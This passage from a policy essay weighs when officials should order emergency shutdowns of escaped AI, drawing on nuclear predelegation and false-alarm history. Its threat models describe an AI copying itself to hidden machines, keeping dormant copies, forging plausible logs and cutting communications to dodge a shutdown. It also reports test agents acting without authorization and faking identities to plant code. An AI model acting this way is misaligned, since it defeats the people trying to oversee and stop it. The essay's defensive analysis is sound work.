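The share of the loss that a stop prevents, e, is probably the hardest number to estimate, and it tends to fall with time. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, described to Gulf News how an AI system might arrange to run on an outside company's computers. Whoever was paying for them might not know it was there, and its developer could no longer switch it off. It could then spread further by hacking or obtaining money. Gruetzemacher identifies a short period, just after a capable system escapes, when it has no backup copies and still depends on computers that people can identify. A stop ordered then could prevent most of the harm.

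The threshold doubles each time e halves. If e starts at 0.3 and halves every hour, the threshold for the $10 billion stop is 3.3% at first, 6.7% after an hour and 13.3% after two. A single alarm, at 8%, would justify the stop after one hour but not after two. Two independent alarms, at 89%, would still be enough after four hours, when the threshold is 53%. After five hours the threshold would be 107%, so the stop would not be worth ordering even if officials were certain the emergency was real.

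The danger grows as the system spreads, but the benefit of a shutdown is limited to the harm it can still prevent.

By the definition Gruetzemacher uses, regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it's impossible, e is zero or close to it, and he sees no point in planning a response. He would rather invest beforehand in measures that turn impossible cases into costly ones, such as switches that let people physically shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware that runs autonomous systems only with cryptographic authorization. Officials may not know during an incident which case they are facing, and would then have to use an average. If they think the system has a 50% chance of being beyond recovery, and that a stop would otherwise prevent 60% of the loss, e is 0.3.

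In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) assesses three options the United States might use, alone and quickly, against a system that had already spread around the world: nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. He doubts that any of them would work reliably. Nobody can know how much a pulse would damage electronics inside buildings without setting one off. The internet has so many alternative routes, many of them outside American control, that a shutdown would probably be incomplete. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the system, and people would have to remove it without the internet. He thinks the AI programs are more likely to succeed than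 the other options, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer also worries that a pulse could do more damage to humanity's ability to respond than to the AI. That would make e negative in the formula, so the stop would add to the loss, and a higher probability of a real emergency would strengthen the case against ordering it.

His pessimism about these three options is convincing, but it doesn't apply to less drastic measures. He left out local steps such as cutting power to data centers, which he thinks would probably be better when officials can identify specific targets.

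The British government has made a broader version of the argument. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in* reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC it "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model or closing infrastructure in Britain would not stop someone from developing and hosting the same model elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a switch in one country would offer little protection. This is a good reason not to expect a national switch to remove the risk from AI in general, but a weaker reason not to have one for a particular incident. If an agent is attacking British hospitals from a building near London, disconnecting the building could prevent a lot of harm, even if the same model is still running in other countries.

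Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, says no technical measure can guarantee that a kill switch would work, especially against a model that copies itself onto household devices, according to HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*. He is probably right, but officials don't need a guarantee. With e at 0.3, the stop in the first row of the table prevents only 30% of the damage, and it is still worth ordering at a probability of 3.3%.

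### Very large losses

Anyone can use this formula to justify any shutdown by describing a big enough disaster. If L is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the threshold for the $10 billion stop falls to 0.03%. That is below the starting probability of 1 in 1,000, so officials would order the stop in every incident they reviewed without waiting for an alarm. If L is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify a stop.

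Part of the answer is that L and e are connected, because a system that could do $100 trillion of damage would probably also be hard to stop. If e is 0.005, the threshold is back up to 2%.

Drastic measures can also cause disasters. Vermeer points out that other countries would probably mistake an electromagnetic pulse for the start of a nuclear war. Suppose the stop has a probability q of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The expected loss from stopping is then at least qL, so L cancels out and p must exceed q ÷ e. If q is 1% and e is 0.1, the emergency must be more than 10% likely to justify the stop, however severe it would be.

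Disconnecting one firm's servers is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so neither answer offers the firm much protection. A large enough L justifies disconnecting it on a slight suspicion. That seems right to the extent that the suspicion comes from something people have observed, such as a hospital's records of an intrusion, but wrong if someone has merely imagined how the firm's agent might become dangerous. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, and an official who tried would be choosing the result herself. She could reasonably ignore probabilities that don't rest on evidence about the particular system, and accept missing some emergencies as a result.

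### Lives and money

If the harm a shutdown causes and the harm it prevents are both counted in lives, the formula doesn't require putting a price on lives, which some people object to. Suppose a regional cutoff would cause 50 deaths through failed emergency calls and delayed treatment, but would prevent 30% of the 10,000 deaths the emergency would otherwise cause. The threshold is then 50 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7%.

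Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and the order would cause the 50 deaths. An official who agreed could give those deaths more weight. If she counted each of them five times, the threshold would be 8.3%. People will disagree about the right weight, but she would have to state the one she used.

It is harder to decide how sure to be when a stop costs mostly money and the emergency threatens mostly lives. Whether or not an official orders the stop, her decision implies a comparison between the two. If the probability of a real emergency is 1%, and a $10 billion stop would prevent 3,000 deaths in one, ordering it would save 30 lives on average, at about $333 million each. Governments usually spend far less than this to prevent a death, so the same money might save more people in other ways. An official who decides against the stop has also set a limit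 on what she will pay to save a life.

### False alarms and cooperation

An emergency stop ordered at exactly the 3.3% threshold has a 29 in 30 chance of being a false alarm. After a few false alarms, data-center operators would probably consult their lawyers before obeying. The next stop would then be slower and prevent less harm, and C doesn't include this effect.

That extra cost, D, applies only when the emergency turns out not to be real, so the threshold becomes (C + D) ÷ (eL + D). If a false alarm would lower e from 0.3 to 0.27 in the next emergency, and there is a 10% chance of another emergency as large, D is $3 billion. The threshold for the $10 billion stop then rises only from 3.3% to 4.3%, but the threshold for taking one site offline rises from under 0.01% to about 1%, roughly 150 times higher.

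The cheapest stops therefore look much more expensive once lost cooperation is counted. D would be smaller for a stop that annoyed only one operator than for one that disrupted half a country, and compensating innocent tenants would reduce it further. But an official who closed a different data center every week because each closure was cheap would eventually find that nobody cooperated.

*RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that halt a robot and restart its task when it seems to be failing. In one setup, a monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% caught 88% of failures, but its measured false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Restarting the robot at every alarm would have been worthwhile only if that rate were below about 1%. These numbers don't apply to emergencies, where a missed failure does far more harm than a spoiled robot task, but they show that a monitor can be good at detecting failures and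 still make things worse if people act on every alarm.

### Reversible steps first

Officials usually have several measures available, so a broad shutdown should have to be better than the best narrower one, not just better than doing nothing, even when the possible disaster is enormous. Suppose that taking one site offline costs $20 million and prevents 30% of a $1 trillion loss, while a regional shutdown costs $10 billion and prevents 32%. The regional shutdown is better than doing nothing if the probability of a real emergency is above 3.1%. But it costs $9.98 billion more than closing the one site and prevents another $20 billion of damage, so the probability would have to be about 50% to justify choosing it instead.

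Narrow steps can also be quick. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. One agent invented fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on July 28, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article. The stop only delayed an experiment, so the institute didn't need to be sure what was happening before it acted.

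A developer serving paying customers can do something similar. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that discovers people are using its model for hacking and political disruption. It restores an hourly cap on prompts but exempts pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. If the company is wrong, most customers face a few days of limited use, but emergency services are not delayed.

A cheap step can also keep a more expensive one worth taking. In the earlier example, waiting for a second alarm before the $10 billion stop saved $6.7 billion more than acting on the first, as long as e didn't fall. If isolating one site for $20 million keeps the system from spreading while officials wait, they get nearly all of that benefit, plus time to find evidence that the system can't influence. Players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues also favored isolating a data center as one of their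 "no-regret" steps.

The strongest reason for acting early on weak evidence is that officials can reverse a disconnection but not an AI's escape. Some disconnections are harder to reverse than others, however. Restarting computers can take much longer than stopping them, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, and no one can reverse a death caused by a missed emergency call. A brief shutdown of a hospital's data center is therefore less reversible than a long shutdown of a training cluster.

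Officials also have to decide when to end a stop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering that lists four ways a control action can go wrong. People can fail to take it, take it unnecessarily, take it too late or continue it for the wrong length of time. The fourth is easy to forget in an emergency. At each renewal, officials should compare the cost of extending the stop with the harm the extension would prevent, and ignore costs already incurred.

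Ending a stop too soon is also dangerous. Gruetzemacher argues that officials who lift it before removing the threat will face that threat again. An adversarial system might have hidden dormant copies that restart at news that restrictions are ending. He would therefore keep each measure against such a system in place until someone has verified that it is safe to lift, whereas after an accident he would reset quickly. If officials don't know at first which kind of incident they have, they could allow a quick reset only for machines that investigators have wiped and rebuilt, since that rule wouldn't require them to know.

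Governments and companies can lower the threshold in advance by making stops cheaper. If hospitals and banks had backups good enough to cut the cost of the broad stop from $10 billion to $2 billion, its threshold would fall from 3.3% to 0.7%. Gruetzemacher thinks leaders would also be more willing to order a stop if they knew the harm it caused would be manageable. Governments and companies can keep e high by making sure they can still stop the AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that a company should never let other systems become so dependent on an AI that it can't be shut down safely. If that happens anyway, the company would have to restore its ability to shut the AI down before letting it continue any work that affects safety.

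A small first shutdown is a mistake if it warns an adversarial system. If an agent is running at three sites and officials disconnect only the first, it could notice that one copy has gone silent and spend the next hour moving the others. Officials who have good reason to think the system is watching for a response should quickly find as many of its machines as they can and disconnect them all at once. This costs more and takes longer to prepare than closing one site, and the agent may be copying itself while they look.

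## Deciding in advance: the nuclear comparison

If a dangerous AI system is copying itself, a shutdown becomes less effective with every minute officials spend getting permission for it. Nuclear planners faced a more extreme version of this problem. The United States dealt with it through predelegation, in which presidents authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

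### Why presidents gave up part of the decision

Only the president can order American forces to use nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack on Washington could have killed him or cut his communications before he gave the order. The radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory and three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the American coast, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that gets government records declassified. If Soviet leaders had believed that killing the president would prevent retaliation, they would have had a reason to try it.

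The Constitution and federal law provide successors to the president, from the vice president down to the cabinet. But Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that one attack could kill most of them, and few of the rest would know how to run a nuclear war. Communications that could survive any attack would have been prohibitively expensive. Predelegation of the authority to use nuclear weapons cost almost nothing, and a president could take that authority back as soon as he was in contact again.

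### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower first gave commanders advance authorization to use nuclear weapons for air defense, against incoming bombers. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorization. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes an early draft that limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed against military targets and required them to tell the president immediately.

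Officials then spent more than two years writing detailed instructions. The commanders who received authority included the heads of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the events that would allow them to act, including a nuclear attack on the United States, a missile launch against it from a submarine, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. Minor clashes did not count. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or his successor.

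The rules varied with the danger, as a 1964 summary for President Lyndon Johnson by his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, shows. According to the National Security Archive, commanders could act without consulting anyone only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. In other cases they had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as the survival of their command allowed. If Soviet forces attacked Americans overseas, commanders could strike those forces but could not automatically attack Soviet territory.

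Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself to keep anyone from assuming authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted to approve any further delegation. He also had Thomas Gates, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, brief the commanders so that they all understood the instructions the same way.

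This didn't fully work. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied Pacific command arrangements in the late 1950s, reported that Admiral Harry Felt had passed his authority down to subordinates because his headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day. General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC until 1957, told a presidential commission that year that he would attack Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing. Apart from one reference to missiles, the instructions also did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so the European commander could have started a nuclear war in response to a conventional invasion.

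President John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place, and Johnson approved a similar version in March 1964. That autumn Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed.

In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers told him that the instructions needed to change. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the existing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The next day Johnson approved a version that allowed a limited response against the country that had attacked and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

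Nobody outside the government knows whether President Richard Nixon kept these rules. Feaver and Geers cite a reported plan to revoke at least some of the authority in 1976, but in 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it still existed.

### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told the Senate that the weapons must always work when the president legitimately orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, civilian control, which can conflict with both.

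The best-known safeguards mostly serve the "never" side. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the means of launching one. In an underground launch center, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Launch crews must also authenticate an order, checking that it came from the president or someone entitled to act for him.

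Predelegation weakens these controls. A commander who must be able to act after losing contact with Washington has to hold everything he needs to issue a valid order, so he could also issue an unauthorized one that looked valid to his subordinates.

Tight controls can fail too, because people find ways around them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied that anyone could ever have launched a missile with that code. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors don't know about.

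The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders in a first strike, and in the 1980s it built a partly automatic launch system called Perimeter. If the system lost contact with political and military leaders and detected nuclear explosions, among other conditions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Perimeter may have reduced the danger of a hasty launch, since leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning was doubtful. But it left very few people who could stop a faulty reading from causing a nuclear war. Feaver says American leaders have long had the technology to remove people from the launch sequence entirely, but every generation has considered this foolhardy.

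### How the warning system checked itself

American commanders wanted two kinds of evidence before they believed an attack was under way. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and minutes later radars on the ground track the missile itself. Something that fools a heat sensor, such as a reflection or a fire, is unlikely to fool a radar too.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes what followed a detection. Duty officers at four command posts compared data by telephone in a "missile display conference". If the threat still looked possible, the head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) called a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have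 brought in the president, but nobody had called one.

In 1979 and the first half of 1980 the officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats, roughly two a week, and more than 3,700 routine ones. Only four incidents reached the next stage, and none was an attack. In one, on October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, the White House aide who took the call, later wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

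### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

| Date | What the screens showed | Why people doubted it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A full-scale Soviet missile attack | Satellites had detected no launches | About six minutes |
| June 3, 1980 | Two submarine missiles, then 200, then about 2,000 land-based ones | No sensor had detected anything, the numbers made no sense, and command posts saw different attacks | Doubts within minutes; the bomber alert ended after 33 |
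| June 6, 1980 | 2,000 land-based missiles at one command post, six missiles at another | The same reasons as on June 3 | 17 minutes |
| September 26, 1983 | One American missile, then four more | Five missiles were too few for a first strike, the satellites were new, and radars showed nothing | A judgment within minutes; near-certainty after about 23 |

In November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live display, and nobody could later reproduce exactly how it happened. Missile crews went on high alert and ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, checking the warning against satellite data took six minutes.

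The errors of June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the fault randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Jimmy Carter, the false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own screens, which got their data by another route. When SAC telephoned, NORAD could say that it saw no attack, but it couldn't see the messages it was sending.

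The procedures also caused trouble. On June 3 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference automatically set off preparations in the Pacific, where an airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have recognized a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it.

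During one of these alarms, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 9, 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. The number 2,200 fits June slightly better, because the faulty chip was filling the messages with twos.

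The Soviet alarm of 1983 came at a worse time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning center near Moscow when his computer reported the launches. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure and had put the odds at about even. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

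Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people in the system had worked as they should in June 1980. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, commanders might have launched the bombers or done something worse. It is hard to estimate the risk of a bad outcome from a few incidents that ended well. Petrov's case is the most worrying, because he had to make his judgment without a second sensor, some minutes before radar could have confirmed a real attack.

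### Where the comparison holds

An official dealing with an escaped AI could also have very little time, although OpenAI's agents needed hours to take over machines at Hugging Face. A system that had prepared copies on other computers might restart there within minutes.

The person with the authority might also be unreachable. In the nuclear case, the danger was that a bomb would hit Washington. In an AI emergency, the phone network might fail, as in the Rogers outage, or the secretary might be asleep or on a plane. A capable system could also imitate officials' voices, so a duty officer might reach someone who sounded like the secretary and have no way to be sure who it was.

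Nuclear warning officers and AI duty officers both face ambiguous warnings, which are easier to handle with practice. The nuclear officers of 1980 reviewed possible attacks about twice a week, so they had a good idea of what false data looked like. An AI duty officer who got two serious calls a year would have no such experience unless she trained on past cases. Training also carries a risk, since exercise data can end up on live screens, as it did in the 1979 alarm. NORAD later changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports. Practice shutdown orders sent to data centers should likewise look different from real ones.

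Feaver and Geers made a similar comparison between nuclear war and cyberattacks. They found that both involve speed, surprise and a need for specialist knowledge, but that two differences called for caution: hackers can hide where an attack came from, unlike countries that launch missiles, and no cyberattack so far threatens a country's survival. An AI running on rented or stolen computers is as hard to trace as a hacker. People disagree mainly about whether an AI could threaten a country's survival, so the second difference might not last.

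### Where it fails

Most shutdowns, unlike nuclear strikes, can be reversed. SAC's bombers could turn back, but only before they reached their targets. Isolating one firm's machines by mistake is still much less serious than launching a mistaken strike, so governments can delegate the authority to order isolation more freely than Eisenhower could delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons. Shutdowns that cause deaths, for example by cutting off a region's emergency calls, are closer to the nuclear case.

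A nuclear commander had weapons and crews trained to obey him, but an official who orders an AI shutdown has no such crews, and private companies own the switches. The shutdown therefore depends on whether a data-center manager will act on a call from a stranger. Nuclear planners tried to make sure that nobody could launch without permission. For an AI shutdown, it is at least as important that the manager answers the phone at any hour, recognizes the order as genuine and knows that the law protects him if he obeys. The government would need to agree on a contact at each site and exchange codes in advance.

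Predelegated nuclear authority was also meant to help deter the Soviet Union by convincing it that retaliation would come even if the president died. A model that escaped through a fault in its training may have no government behind it, and nobody knows whether the prospect of a shutdown would make such a model behave better or hide more carefully. Without deterrence, there is less reason to guarantee that a shutdown always works, to accept false alarms for that guarantee, or to keep the arrangements secret. The government could publish who holds the authority and what its limits are, while keeping the contact lists and codes private.

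The most serious difference is in the evidence. The chip that failed in June 1980 produced random numbers, and its errors were detectable because different command posts saw different attacks. An AI trying to avoid a shutdown could produce consistent and plausible false data, as the agent in the Brown scenario does with its logs. It might also interfere with the alarm by getting into the messages between the people who have to confer. Perimeter's reliance on lost contact would be especially risky here because an AI that could cut communications could meet that condition itself.

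Confirmation by two kinds of sensor is still the most useful idea to borrow, provided that the suspect system can't reach both sources. The two sources could be traffic records that someone else keeps and electricity meters. Data centers commonly meter each customer's power, so a firm would have to explain why its logs show idle machines while its meter shows heavy power use. The meter wouldn't show what the machines were doing, however, and it is useless if the agent controls the building's systems.

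### What the order would contain

Presidents and ministers can delegate only the powers they have. American law provides no clear power to disconnect a data center because of what its software is doing, so Congress would first have to create one and say who may exercise it. Australia's law, which requires the home affairs minister to decide personally on any intervention, would need an amendment. India's telecom rules, under which a less senior official's order can stand for 24 hours, are the closest existing model.

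The table sets out a possible American order alongside Eisenhower's instructions. The numbers for the AI order are suggestions, and exercises would probably change them.

| Element | Eisenhower's instructions | A predelegated AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A few top commanders, with further delegation needing approval | The duty director at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and two named deputies, acting with an FBI duty officer |
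| Trigger | A specified kind of attack; for most uses, also no contact with the president | A system at a known location is breaking into other people's computers, two independent records show it, and the operator has not stopped it within 30 minutes of a call |
| Permitted measures | Widest freedom at sea and in the upper atmosphere | Isolating identified machines and suspending their credentials; a whole data center only if lives are in danger and the secretary is unreachable |
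| Time limit | Until the commander can reach the president | 24 hours, then 72 if the secretary confirms |
| Notification | An immediate report to the president | The secretary and the operator immediately; affected tenants within an hour; a public report within a week |

Requiring the FBI officer to agree copies the two-person rule. It protects against an overeager director or one the AI has deceived, as long as the two officials check the evidence separately. If both rely on the same summary, the second official's agreement adds little protection.

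The trigger leaves out loss of control, which is hard to prove in time. Requiring the official to call the operator first gives an honest company the chance to stop the system itself. But if the system is reading the company's communications, the call may alert it too, so the official should telephone someone whose number she already has and avoid email. If she has good evidence that the system is watching the operator's staff, the order should let her skip the call and explain why in writing.

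The permitted measures follow Eisenhower's distinction between firing at a bomber over the ocean and attacking a country. Under the threshold formula, weak evidence is enough to justify narrow steps, and the official could take them without asking anyone more senior. Only the secretary or the president could order broader measures, however urgent they seemed: withdrawing a model nationwide, closing a cloud region, cutting power to many sites or cutting off a region's internet. Using them by mistake could do more harm than a real incident of the kind seen so far.

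Suppose the hospital in the Brown scenario calls at 2 a.m. By 3:30 the duty director has the hospital's intrusion records and the data-center operator's traffic records, which match and which the firm doesn't control. She calls the firm, which insists its logs are clean and does nothing. At 4:00 the FBI officer reviews both records and agrees, and the operator disconnects the firm's machines a few minutes later. The secretary hears about it at once and has until the following night to confirm the order or let it lapse.

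If the agent had sent its traffic through a stranger's computer, she would have no power to act. A looser order would let her act, but she might then disconnect the stranger.

In this example, the director spends two hours gathering and checking evidence, and predelegation saves only the time it would take to wake and persuade the secretary. That could be 20 minutes, or the rest of the night if the secretary wanted lawyers to review the question first. The larger benefit may be that lawyers, companies and officials would have to settle in advance what counts as enough evidence. Nuclear commanders needed predelegation because there might be nobody left alive to ask, which is unlikely in most AI incidents.

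### The case against it

Feaver and Geers give good reasons to doubt that cyber defenders need much predelegated authority. System administrators can already block malicious traffic on their own networks, most attacks take many steps that defenders can interrupt, and modern communications let a president follow a distant operation in real time. A hospital could cut its own connections without anyone's order. These are strong reasons not to delegate broad shutdowns, but they are weaker when the order covers only one firm's machines, because the hospital can't protect the few hundred other organizations the agent has entered.

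Standing orders also go out of date. The plan to strike both the Soviet Union and China remained in place until 1968, years after the two countries had fallen out. Feaver and Geers warn that rules for cyber operations could become obsolete even faster. An AI order that named particular models or companies might be wrong within months. The safest answer is to make the authority expire every year, so that someone has to reread it before renewing it.

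Another objection is that criminals, foreign governments or the AI itself could try to trigger the order. A criminal who planted matching records at two companies could get a competitor's servers disconnected for a day. An escaped system might frame a different system, or the investigators hunting it, and move while officials were busy. Requiring independent records makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A predelegated order that takes down only identified machines limits what a forger could achieve, which is another reason to keep the authority narrow.

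Officials might also use the power too readily for political reasons, or too rarely. LeMay's remark about Soviet bombers suggests that the nuclear danger was a commander eager to act. An AI duty director may be more likely to hesitate, because people will see the hospital or payroll company she disconnected but not the attack she prevented. Clear conditions help with both problems, since she can show afterward that she followed them.

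The danger is greatest when the affected systems belong to another state. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses a line the other has drawn. A duty officer who remotely disabled a server abroad could also cause unintended escalation. The foreign government might see only that an American agency had attacked a computer on its territory, perhaps one that also supported a hospital. If the two countries were already in a crisis, it might treat this as the start of a larger attack.

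Feaver and Geers would let officials use authority delegated in advance to act against foreign computers if the other government won't cooperate or irreparable harm would occur before it could. They suggest notifying the foreign system's administrator and police during the operation. This seems too permissive for an AI incident, because officials may have misidentified the computer and the foreign government may have done nothing wrong. The order in the table should therefore apply only to companies and machines inside the country, and any operation abroad should require a decision by the president.

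A domestic shutdown can affect other countries, just as a fault in Virginia disrupted British banks. Several data centers going offline at once might also look like preparation for war. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American false alert could cause a Soviet one, and an official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that allies who learned of the secret nuclear instructions would restrict American forces or expel them. Allies might likewise move their data elsewhere if they discovered that an American duty officer could disconnect it without telling them. The government should show allies the rules beforehand and notify any affected country within the hour, using direct lines such as the one the United States and Russia set up in 2013 for cyber incidents.

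If the order covered only domestic machines and the agent moved from Virginia to a data center in Frankfurt, the duty director could only pass the evidence to German officials, who might need hours to act. The wait could be shorter if Germany had a duty officer with the same authority who had practiced the call with her.
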